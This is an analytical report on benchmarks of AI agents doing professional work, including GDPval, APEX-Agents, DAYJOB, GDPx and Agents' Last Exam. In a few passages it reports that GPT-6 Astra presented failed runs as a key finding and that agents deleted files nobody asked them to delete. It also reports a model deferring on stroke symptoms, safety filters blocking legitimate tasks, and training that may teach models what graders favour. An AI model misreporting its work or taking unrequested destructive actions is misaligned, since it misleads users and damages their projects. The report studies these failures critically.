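The corrupt files and missing parts look like the easiest problems to fix, since an agent only has to open its own files and compare them with the brief, but fixing them would not have been enough. Together they affected at most 53 per cent of deliverables. Agents failed more than 97 per cent of projects overall, so almost all of the other deliverables, which made up at least 47 per cent of the total, must have failed for other reasons.

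Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work. This is most serious in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at a result from several angles or interacting with it. An agent that can write the code for Mega Merge but cannot play it has no good way to find out that the objects stick to the walls, which a person would notice by playing the game. In July 2026, the Center still listed playtesting a real-time game and transcribing music among the jobs that a professional can do quickly but AI cannot do.

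These percentages describe agents from 2025, and the mix of problems has probably changed since. The July examples are complete enough for the Center to criticise details such as the shape of a prong. Evaluators take longer to find a flaw like that than to notice an empty file.

The successes at launch were mostly in audio and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also did well at designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, collecting data from the web and coding interactive charts. Manus, for example, successfully made two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements that had to combine the client's recipe photos with the text of a 20 per cent discount offer.

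In most of these projects, the agent could produce the result with one tool it already used well, such as an image generator or a code editor. The Halloween project needs only two good pictures with the right words on them, not a matching 3D model or a plan that a builder can follow.

However, there is little evidence about the successes. The six agents at launch produced 25 acceptable deliverables between them, and several of those may have been for the same projects. Welingelichte Kringen's November article lists nearly the same strengths: audio, images, reports and data retrieval. It attributes the list to Scale AI, whose leaderboard page already had a very similar list when the best agent was completing six projects. The list may therefore be weak evidence about the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed. Many of them could be audio, image and report projects, but a model that completes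 99 projects may well have started to succeed at some of the animation, CAD and architecture work that Fable 5 failed at in July.

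## What does a GDPval score mean?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval in December 2025, while the best published score on the Remote Labor Index before July 2026 was 4.2 per cent. Models of the same generation had very different scores even though both suites compare the AI's work with a professional's. The kind of tasks in GDPval and the way graders judge the work help explain the gap.

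### How an expert writes a task

OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and an average of 14. About one in ten applicants passed the screening. Each recruit then wrote a practice task, which an experienced reviewer had to approve before the recruit could contribute to GDPval itself (Patwardhan et al.).

A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own deliverable. The experts drew on work from their careers and replaced confidential details with realistic invented ones. Each draft then went through four checks.

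1. An OpenAI model flags possible problems, such as missing files or a request that looks like five minutes' work. The expert decides whether to act on them.
2. A generalist reviewer confirms that the task follows the project's rules.
3. A reviewer from the same occupation judges whether the task is typical of the job, and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided.
4. Another expert sends comments back to the writer until the task is good enough.

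Reviewers looked at each task five times on average, and at least three times.

The third check matters a lot for what the score means, because it filters out work that depends on things only the writer knows. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that need proprietary software or conversations with other people. The remaining requests are clear, but perhaps not unusually clear. Experts rated 89 per cent of the public ones as well-specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work, and under 3 per cent as overspecified. But the experts were judging written assignments, and in many jobs the hard part comes before anyone has written the assignment down.

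OpenAI made 220 of the 1,320 tasks public, five for each of the 44 occupations, and all the scores in the 2025 paper come from those 220. The usual figure of seven hours per task is a rough average. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the public tasks in their cost calculations but elsewhere list a mean of 9.5 hours for the same tasks. The median is five hours, and a quarter of the tasks take less than two and a half.

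### From a request to a verdict

For example, the task of preparing a price quote for a medical-equipment manufacturer's prospective client might include two files, a price list and an email from the client, and require a one-page PDF.

The model gets the request and the files together. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, while Claude, Gemini and Grok ran in their makers' own apps. To prepare a price quote, for example, the model reads the price list, works out the total, writes the PDF and submits it. It can't ask the sales manager whether this client gets a discount, and it gets no comments on a first draft.

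A grader from the same occupation then opens the request, the files and two unlabelled PDFs, one from the AI and one from the expert who wrote the task. The grader decides whether the AI's quote is better than the expert's, as good, or worse, and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. If both totals are right but the AI's quote leaves out the delivery terms the client asked about, the grader will probably prefer the expert's, and the AI loses. If the AI's quote has the terms and a clearer layout, it may win. If the grader judges the two equally good, it's a tie.

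Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each attempt. They calculated each model's win-or-tie rate from the resulting 1,980 judgments, nine per task.

Two experts judging the same work agree only about 71 per cent of the time, so a single verdict depends partly on who gives it. The comparison is also not fully blind, because AI deliverables sometimes contain clues to their origin. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who guessed which deliverable came from an AI could have been biased for or against it.

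### Why 50 per cent is not half of all jobs

At a win-or-tie rate of 50 per cent, graders prefer the expert's deliverable in half of the comparisons, but there may be no particular half of the work that an employer could give to the model. A model could score 50 per cent by always winning on 110 tasks and always losing on the other 110, or by winning about half the time on every task. In the first case, an employer could stop paying people for the 110 tasks that the model wins. In the second, someone would have to check every deliverable and often redo it.

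Each verdict also compares the model's work with the expert's. A quote with a wrong total could win if the expert's quote had a worse mistake, and a usable quote could lose to a better one. So the win-or-tie rate doesn't measure what share of deliverables are correct or what share a client would accept.

GDPval tests tasks rather than whole jobs, and OpenAI says that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that people can write down. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. In GDPval, someone has already made that decision, and the model only has to write the brief.

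The score is more useful for judging whether a model's work is as good as an expert's on these tasks, but ties complicate this because the score counts them along with wins. A model that scores 47.6 per cent loses 52.4 per cent of its comparisons, so it is behind the experts however many ties there are. A model that scores 70.9 per cent loses 29.1 per cent, so it wins more often than it loses only if ties make up less than 41.8 per cent of all comparisons (70.9 − 29.1).

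### The results in September 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6 per cent, the highest of seven models. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported that GPT-5 came second. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error on Claude's score could be as large as 6.6 points either way, so Claude may have been level with the experts or clearly behind them.

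Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. It led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead and win rates were low overall. However, plain-text tasks and slide tasks come from different occupations, so file type may not be the cause of these differences.

Models also did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the best models were close to the experts, while in some other sectors every model did badly. Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar spread between occupations. But each occupation has only five public tasks, so a single task can move its score by 20 points. These results therefore don't show that AI is ready to do one job and not another.

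#### Why models lost

Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to categorize the graders' written reasons for rejecting the AI's work. The table adds up their figures, which are shares of all deliverables.

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missed instructions (missing parts, wrong format) | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
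| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Total | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

Gemini and Grok often left out promised files or failed to use the data they had. Claude and GPT-5 made far fewer of these careless mistakes.

The categories are rough. In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues blamed GPT-5's losses mainly on formatting, but in the revised figures, missed instructions are the bigger problem. The labels also leave most losses unexplained. GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons, but only 18 per cent of its deliverables have a label. In many of the unlabelled losses, the expert's version was probably just better. The low rate of factual errors may also be an undercount, because it includes only errors that a grader noticed and gave as a reason.

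#### How bad the losses were

Patwardhan and colleagues then showed other experts the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost and asked how serious the failures were. About 3 per cent of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The paper's examples include a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud and an insult to a customer. Insulting a customer is a real risk in GDPval, where one kind of task is to answer a dissatisfied customer by email. Another 26 per cent or so of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In 23 per cent of cases, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the AI's work was better. In the remaining 48 per cent or so, the AI's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

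If 29 per cent of GPT-5's losses were unfit for use, then about 18 per cent of all its deliverables were unfit (0.29 × 0.61). The other 82 per cent were usable, assuming that the wins and ties were. GPT-5's score of 39 per cent therefore greatly understates how often it produced something usable. But about 1.8 per cent of its deliverables were catastrophic, so a company that used it for 1,000 such tasks without checking the work could expect about 18 catastrophic deliverables.

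The 23 per cent of reversed verdicts don't justify raising GPT-5's score, because nobody rechecked its wins, and other experts might have reversed some of those too.

#### A shorter prompt

To test how much GPT-5 relied on the detail in the prompts, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their original length on average. They removed information about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result.

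GPT-5 did worse when given shorter prompts, and struggled to work out the missing context. This supports the view that GDPval scores overstate how well a model would do with the vague instructions common at work. The size of the drop can't be applied to the main results, because the experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks. The experiment also didn't test professionals, who would probably have done worse with the shorter prompts too, but in a real office would have asked someone for the missing context.

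### Scores since the paper

Every score in this table comes from OpenAI, including Claude's.

| Published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| September 2025 | o4-mini | 29.1% |
| September 2025 | o3 | 35.2% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |

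Patwardhan and colleagues define the figures for the first four models as wins alone, but the figures probably include ties, because GPT-5's 39.0 per cent is almost the same as the 38.8 per cent that OpenAI later used as the comparison for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

OpenAI wrote GDPval, ran it and sells most of the models in the table. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the company launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 under growing pressure from Google and Anthropic. Both facts are reasons to want outside confirmation of the scores. But OpenAI published the first results with a competitor's model at the top, which it had no commercial reason to do.

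The rise to 70.9 per cent was much faster than the earlier trend. Scores rose by a little under two points a month from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025, then by 32 points in the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, or eight points a month. (GPT-5 came out in August, though The Decoder describes this as a month's progress.) Extending the earlier trend in September 2025 would have given a forecast of about 46 per cent for December.

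One possible reason is that OpenAI trained its newer models for this kind of work. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and the score rose. Such training could make a model better at producing office documents in general, or mainly teach it what graders like. Either way, a jump on GDPval is weaker evidence of progress in other kinds of work. In fact, the highest score on the Remote Labor Index barely rose before July 2026.

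OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as the first model to perform at or above the level of human experts on well-specified tasks. If its figures are right, that's a fair description of the result, but it applies only to well-specified tasks.

### GDPval-AA and its Elo ratings

Artificial Analysis, the evaluation firm behind AA-Briefcase, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the same scaffold, with a command line and a web browser. This makes the comparison between companies' models fairer than in OpenAI's paper, where rival models ran in different apps.

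The comparisons also differ in that AI judges pick the better of two models' work, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings. An older copy of the leaderboard in LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,633 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,606. A gap of 27 points means the judges would prefer Sonnet's work about 54 per cent of the time.

But 1,633 doesn't show how either model compares with a person. Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predicted results the same. The scale therefore needs a fixed point, and for version 2.1 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. A model rated 1,700 would be expected to beat DeepSeek's in about 64 per cent of comparisons, but it could be above or below the level of an expert.

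The wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, on systems-analysis.ru, claims that in June 2026 Artificial Analysis moved the scale so that the human experts' deliverables sat at roughly 1,000. If that still held in version 2.1, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be 600 points ahead of the experts and would beat them 97 per cent of the time. By OpenAI's own figure, GPT-5.2 Pro beat or tied with experts only 74 per cent of the time. A lead as large as DeepSeek's seems more likely to come from a change of scale, or from AI judges favouring AI work, than from a real difference in quality, so it would be unwise to treat 1,000 as human parity.

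Ratings from different versions can't form a trend either, because both the judges and the fixed point have changed.

### GDPval v2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

By November 2026, OpenAI was using a successor called GDPval v2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as an internal benchmark of complex, long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model scored highest of those OpenAI tested. It scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and used 22 per cent fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model generates. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol.

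These results show that the new models are better and more efficient than the old ones at whatever tasks the suite contains. They are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing such projects reliably, because a gain of 6.2 points could take a model from 30 per cent to 36 or from 90 to 96. They also can't be compared with the earlier scores, which rose from 12.5 to 74 per cent, because the tasks are new. The benchmark is internal, so other researchers can't rerun it as Artificial Analysis did with the original tasks.

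### Why models scored 70 per cent here and under 5 per cent on freelance projects

The best scores on GDPval have been much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index from the beginning. In autumn 2025, they were 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. By early 2026, they had risen to 74 per cent and about 4 per cent.

Task length explains part of the gap between the two scores. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a person 11.5 hours, compared with five hours for a public GDPval task, and models do worse on longer tasks. Suppose a model's chance of success shrinks by the same factor with every extra hour of work. If it succeeds on 70.9 per cent of five-hour tasks, it will succeed on about 45 per cent of 11.5-hour tasks (0.709 to the power of 2.3). The calculation is crude, and some freelance projects are far longer than the median, but length alone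 probably can't explain a drop from about 70 per cent to 4 per cent.

The context supplied probably accounts for less of the difference. A GDPval request may specify the location of the data, the method and the format, and the experiment with shorter prompts suggests that these details help. Some freelance projects leave more to the worker. The tree-care advertisement, for example, came with only a voice-over. But models also failed projects in the index that had very detailed briefs, such as the apartment with six furniture layouts.

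The file types look more important. GDPval includes some video, audio and CAD work, but most of its occupations produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. Only three of the 44 (film and video editors, audio and video technicians, and producers and directors) are mainly about video or sound. They account for 15 of the 220 public tasks, so a model that failed all of them would lose at most seven points. The Remote Labor Index has many more projects in animation, architecture, 3D design and games. Models have been much worse at producing and checking this kind of work than at writing a memo. GPT-5 had trouble even with slides, and 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues cut that to 64 per cent with a prompt that told it to look at its own files.

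The effect of the pass standard is harder to judge, because it can raise or lower scores. A Remote Labor Index project can have many parts, and one flaw that makes the work unusable fails the whole project. If a model got each of ten parts right 70 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right in 2.8 per cent of projects. At least three quarters of GDPval's public tasks need no more than one file, and the grader chooses the better deliverable overall, so one with a weak section can still win.

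Disagreement between graders also raises weak models' GDPval scores a little, because graders will sometimes prefer inferior work or call it a tie. But GPT-4o won or tied only about 12.5 per cent of the time, so luck can't add much more than that.

GDPval's standard is strict in another way. Most of GPT-5's losses were usable work that was worse than an expert's. If the graders had only asked whether a client could use the result, GPT-5's score would have been about 82 per cent instead of 39. The Remote Labor Index also requires work at least as good as the professional's, but its evaluators found that most of the early AI deliverables were unusable. Its projects must therefore have been much harder for the models than GDPval's tasks, whatever the standard.

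The later scores on the index support the same conclusion. Between July and November 2026, the best result on the same 240 projects rose from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent. Unless the evaluators had become more lenient, such a quick rise suggests that scores had been near zero because of the models' limited ability rather than the standard.

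## How do AI agents do when they must find the context themselves?

GDPval tasks rarely require any searching. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAYJOB* that the average request in the 220 public tasks is 337 words long, and that 43 per cent of the tasks have no input files. Their own suite, also called DAYJOB, has 130 healthcare and finance tasks. Its requests average only 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, but the average task comes with 20 files or more. The best AI model passes about a quarter of its attempts.

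Agents also score low on other suites where they must find information themselves. But those suites differ from GDPval in several other ways, so missing context may not be the main reason for the low scores.

### A $26 million mistake that nobody mentioned

In one DAYJOB task, an employee is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and wants to know whether there is any reason not to send them that day. The folder contains 13 files, including price lists from several sources, exports from the accounting system, two emails and the firm's rules on which price source to use.

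The request doesn't mention prices. The agent has to discover that someone typed ten share prices into the system by hand, then compare them with the source screenshots. One screenshot gives a price in South African cents, but the system treats the number as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million. To pass, the agent has to find this error, quantify it and advise against sending the reports. It also has to leave unchanged a price that is correct after a share split.

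OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, with a combined effect of $132,000, and advised holding the reports. But it missed the larger error, which involved cents, and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold the reports. An employee who followed its advice would have fixed the two smaller errors and sent out the reports with the larger one still in them.

This task would have been much easier if the agent had received a detailed brief with a list of the files that matter, an instruction to check the prices by hand, and a warning that one of them looked wrong.

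### Searching through a project's files

APEX-Agents mainly tests the first of these difficulties, finding the right files. In one short task, a banker wants a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts of a given date. The request specifies both sources, but the agent has to find them in a project folder. It can use nine applications, including email, chat and spreadsheets, but it can't search the web or ask questions.

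In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0 per cent of the 480 tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 23.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The best scores by field were 27.3 per cent for investment banking, 25.9 for corporate law and 22.7 for consulting.

Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0 per cent of the tasks but all eight times on only 11.0 per cent. On 29 per cent of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs but not others, so it must have been possible to find the files it needed.

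They also compared successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task. The successful runs were about six steps shorter on average. Vidgen and colleagues think this is because agents in failed runs often keep using a tool that isn't helping. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, although no task called for it. Such deletions were rare, but on a real project one could do more damage than a wrong answer.

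Later scores on APEX-Agents may be higher than those from January partly because of better tools or longer reasoning. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that the public leaderboard uses the models' maximum reasoning settings and the latest version of the test software, and that a revision in July 2026 added connections to financial data and company filings.

#### Two thousand files and eight hours

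GDPx has the largest search problem of these suites, the mock private-equity deal with about 2,000 files. In such a deal, an investment firm decides whether to buy a company and how much to pay. Its analysts compare the seller's claims with the contracts, accounts and correspondence, then put the results into a financial model.

An agent that spent its full eight-hour limit reading the 2,000 files would have 14.4 seconds for each and no time left to build the model. AI can read a short document much faster than that, but it can't keep them all in its working memory at once, so it has to search, take notes and decide what to ignore.

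Small search failures add up. If the price depends on 20 facts in different files and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, it will find them all about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). An analyst's misses add up in the same way, but an analyst can ask the seller or a colleague when something seems to be missing.

GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 leads SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

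The zeros in finance and law probably have more to do with how hard these particular tasks are than with the fields as a whole. The suite has only about 19 tasks per field on average, and a model that fails all 19 could still have a true success rate as high as 15 per cent on similar tasks. All the finance tasks come from one start-up and all the legal tasks from another, so each zero also depends on one supplier's idea of a suitable task. Much older models completed about a quarter of the banking and legal tasks in APEX-Agents.

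### Working out what the client needs

The hard part of a task can also be deciding what a good answer would contain. The Epoch Automation Reports test this with work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They grew out of a trial in February 2026, where agents failed all three tasks that an Epoch AI researcher had picked to represent his job.

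In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report results for six models on five kinds of work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average rubric score of 65 per cent. The rubrics list the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, so automating a task would be acceptable only if a model scored 100 per cent, and none did. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every output or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

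A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why 65 per cent may not be close to success. When it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the write-up would have been misled, even if Astra had done the rest of the work well.

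The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment. Epoch's designers have a recognisable style, and Fable 5.1 received many examples of it. Although it had all the context, it didn't learn from the examples what to leave out. It made a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

Every model failed, but this is less informative than it seems, because Hong and colleagues removed a task that AI could already do, which was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers remove every task that AI learns to do, models will always fail the remaining ones, no matter how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

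#### A deadline the client didn't ask about

Sometimes a professional should tell clients something they don't know to ask about. *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments from the data company Surge AI, includes one about a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

OpenAI's Astra correctly told the seller that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But sellers usually need to have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale, so she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Astra mentioned this risk in none of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be luck, though Surge AI may have picked the example because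 it was striking.

#### Finding a problem but not raising it

An agent can also find a problem and then not act on it. In one DAYJOB healthcare task, a clinician wants to send a patient home with a diagnosis of Bell's palsy, a facial weakness that usually goes away, and asks only for a reading of the lab results. But the patient's record mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which could mean a torn artery and a risk of stroke.

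GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the symptoms could have such a cause. It then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and concluded that discharging the patient was reasonable. The model had already found the evidence but gave too much weight to what the clinician had written, so a better search tool would not have helped. A Grok model from xAI made the same connection and recommended keeping the patient for emergency tests.

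### Failing with a complete brief

Agents' Last Exam is a useful comparison because its tasks are difficult even though the brief and files contain everything an agent needs. An expert submits a finished project, and the organisers turn it into a task with a description, input files, the right software and a way to check the result. Before the organisers accept the task, other experts confirm that the reference answer is correct and that an agent has enough information to reach it.

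One task is to transcribe an orchestral recording. The brief gives the piece, the composer, the tempo, all 27 instruments and the names of the three files to deliver. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 exported a music file but apparently not the printed score or the required screenshot, and it scored zero. In another task, an agent had to simulate how plastic flows into a mould. It opened the right project and set up the software, but some of the numbers it submitted were estimates instead of simulation results, and it scored 48 per cent.

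Most tasks have a hard gate, a condition that the work must meet before it can earn any credit. For a task on programming a cutting machine, the gate is that the tool must not collide with anything. If the program passes, the score depends on how closely the simulated part matches the reference:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

A part with 80 per cent of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2.0 mm would score 86 per cent. The same part would score zero if the tool hit the machine while making it, which is reasonable because a collision could wreck a real machine.

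In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent software running GPT-5.5 had the highest overall rate of full passes, at 24.0 per cent. It passed 38.1 per cent of the tasks in the easiest tier and none of the 38 in the hardest. A few other systems passed one task in that tier.

Sun and colleagues used another AI model to sort Opus 4.7's failures by cause. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The researchers conclude that agents mainly lack specialist knowledge, not the ability to carry out a plan. A third of the public tasks call for graphical software, such as a video editor, but agents often tried to avoid it by writing scripts.

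By November, OpenAI was using the suite to advertise its new models. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score was 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2's. A higher partial-credit score doesn't necessarily mean that the new model fully completes more tasks.

The comparison with Fable 5.2 is also less certain than the one with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because another model took over on the other nine. If Fable 5.2 averaged 60 per cent on the 113, nine perfect scores would raise its average by 3.0 points, and nine zeros would lower it by 4.4. GPT-6.2 Astra would still lead, by between about 2.5 and 10 points.

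The November scores may not include the hardest tasks, either. In June, the two easier tiers had 67 and 55 tasks, a total of exactly 122. If OpenAI tested its models only on those tiers, the results can't show whether agents have begun to pass any of the hardest tasks.

### Is missing context the reason for the low scores?

Why agents fail matters for predicting when AI will automate work. If they fail mainly because nobody has given them the context, an employer could get much more out of current models by having someone write better briefs and pick out the right files. Better briefs won't help much if the cause is a lack of specialist knowledge or mistakes on long tasks. Grading or safety filters could also cause low scores.

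#### Strict grading

Most of these suites require an agent to meet every criterion, so good work can still be scored as a failure. The table compares full success with a looser measure for the same systems.

| Suite | Date | System | Full success | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 39.5% average rubric score |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier | June 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 64.7% average partial credit |
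| Agents' Last Exam, middle tier | June 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 22.7% | 36.0% average partial credit |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | June 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 11.2% average partial credit |
| DAYJOB, healthcare | September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 62.4% of attempts met at least 90% of criteria |
| DAYJOB, finance | September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 23.9% | 58.3% of attempts met at least 90% of criteria |

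Strict grading lowers pass rates a lot on DAYJOB because the rubrics are long. If a rubric has 48 criteria, about the median for healthcare, and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*, it will meet all of them with probability *p*⁴⁸. A pass rate of 24.7 per cent then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.971, so an agent could meet 97 per cent of the criteria on average and still fail about three quarters of the time.

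But such rare, scattered mistakes can't fully explain Opus 5.5's score. An agent that made only these would meet at least 90 per cent of the criteria in about 99 per cent of attempts, but Opus 5.5 did so in only 62.4 per cent. In the other attempts, it missed at least five of the 48 criteria, so its mistakes came in clusters.

One early error can cause a cluster like this. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had to compare the costs of processing cheques in-house and outsourcing the work. It counted electronic payments as printed cheques, which gave 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138. The rest of its analysis was consistent, but the wrong count led it to recommend outsourcing, which would have cost more at the true volume.

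Weaker models also do badly under looser grading. On DAYJOB, half of the 30 model configurations met 90 per cent of the criteria in 6.4 per cent of healthcare attempts or fewer. A looser threshold can also pass work with serious mistakes, because Finley and colleagues don't weight the criteria by importance. In the fund task, an agent could find the $26 million error, give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, and still meet 95 per cent of the criteria.

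#### Harder tasks

Task length, the simplest measure of difficulty, doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval. It scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval and 23.0 per cent on APEX-Agents a month later, even though the APEX-Agents tasks are shorter. They take a professional less than two hours on average, compared with almost seven for GDPval's public tasks.

However, short tasks can still be hard, and some test makers look for tasks that models fail. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could try out drafts on GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then revise them. Those three models all scored between 18.3 and 18.4 per cent, well behind Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Revising tasks after these trials may be why Gemini 3 Flash unexpectedly beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that the way the tasks were chosen lowered some scores by a few points, but probably not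 by the 48 points that separate GPT-5.2's two results.

Difficulty better explains the results on GDPx and Agents' Last Exam. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks hard enough to challenge models they consider to be at the edge of human knowledge, and they chose fields by how much they expect AI to earn there rather than by share of GDP. Neither strict grading nor missing context can explain the scores on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, where agents had all the information they needed and scored only 11.2 per cent even with partial credit.

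DAYJOB is harder to interpret because its tasks differ from GDPval's in both length and context. Its creators estimate that the tasks would take a professional 13.6 hours on average in healthcare and 16.6 in finance, at least twice as long as GDPval's.

#### Safety filters

AI companies use filters to stop their models from helping with dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon, but the filters sometimes block legitimate tasks. Kan and colleagues warn that these blocks lower the overall GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They also suspect that weaker filters helped Gemini 4 Carbon get the best score in biology.

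The filters affect three of the 11 fields: cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). If SemiAnalysis gives each field equal weight, Opus 5.5 averaged at most 16.5 per cent (12.0 × 11/8) in the other eight. That maximum assumes the filters blocked everything in the three affected fields and Opus 5.5 scored zero in them. Its score would therefore be low even if those three fields didn't count.

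Filters are even less likely to explain the zeros in finance and law, which are not among the three fields. A filter for dangerous biology is unlikely to block a price check on an investment fund or a question about selling a flat.

#### What is left for context to explain

The best evidence that context matters is still that GPT-5 did worse when the GDPval prompts were shortened, because the work stayed the same. But most of those tasks came with no more than one file, so the experiment tested how GPT-5 handled incomplete instructions, not how well it could search through hundreds of documents.

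DAYJOB provides weaker evidence. Of the 23 model configurations that passed at least one attempt, 21 did better in finance than in healthcare. The finance tasks have more files, longer rubrics and longer estimated times, which should make them harder, but their requests are also longer and may supply more of the context. With only two fields to compare, models could just as easily have done better because they know more about finance than about medicine.

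AI agents probably do worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval in large part because they must search through a project's files for context. The tasks are short, and strict grading can't account for the whole gap, because GPT-5.2 met only 38.7 per cent of the criteria on average. Having to find the context is the most obvious remaining difference, but the size of its effect is uncertain because GDPval compares an AI's work with an expert's and APEX-Agents does not.

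A more direct test would run the same agents twice on the same DAYJOB tasks, once with the original request and once with a longer one that names the relevant files and the points to check. Most of the tasks and rubrics are public, so other researchers could do this. If Opus 5.5 passed most of its attempts with the longer request, missing context would be the main problem, and a company could give agents much of the work if it was willing to write detailed requests. Someone would still have to know what to put in them. In the fund task, for example, telling the agent to check the units of one share price would leave almost nothing for it to find.

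## How much do the judge and the setup change the score?

In an experiment by the Center for AI Safety, an AI judge scored GPT-5.5 about 12 points higher on the Remote Labor Index than human evaluators did. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which was under 10 points. The setup also affects the score, because a model that fails a project in one hour might finish it if given a day and better software.

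### When experts disagree

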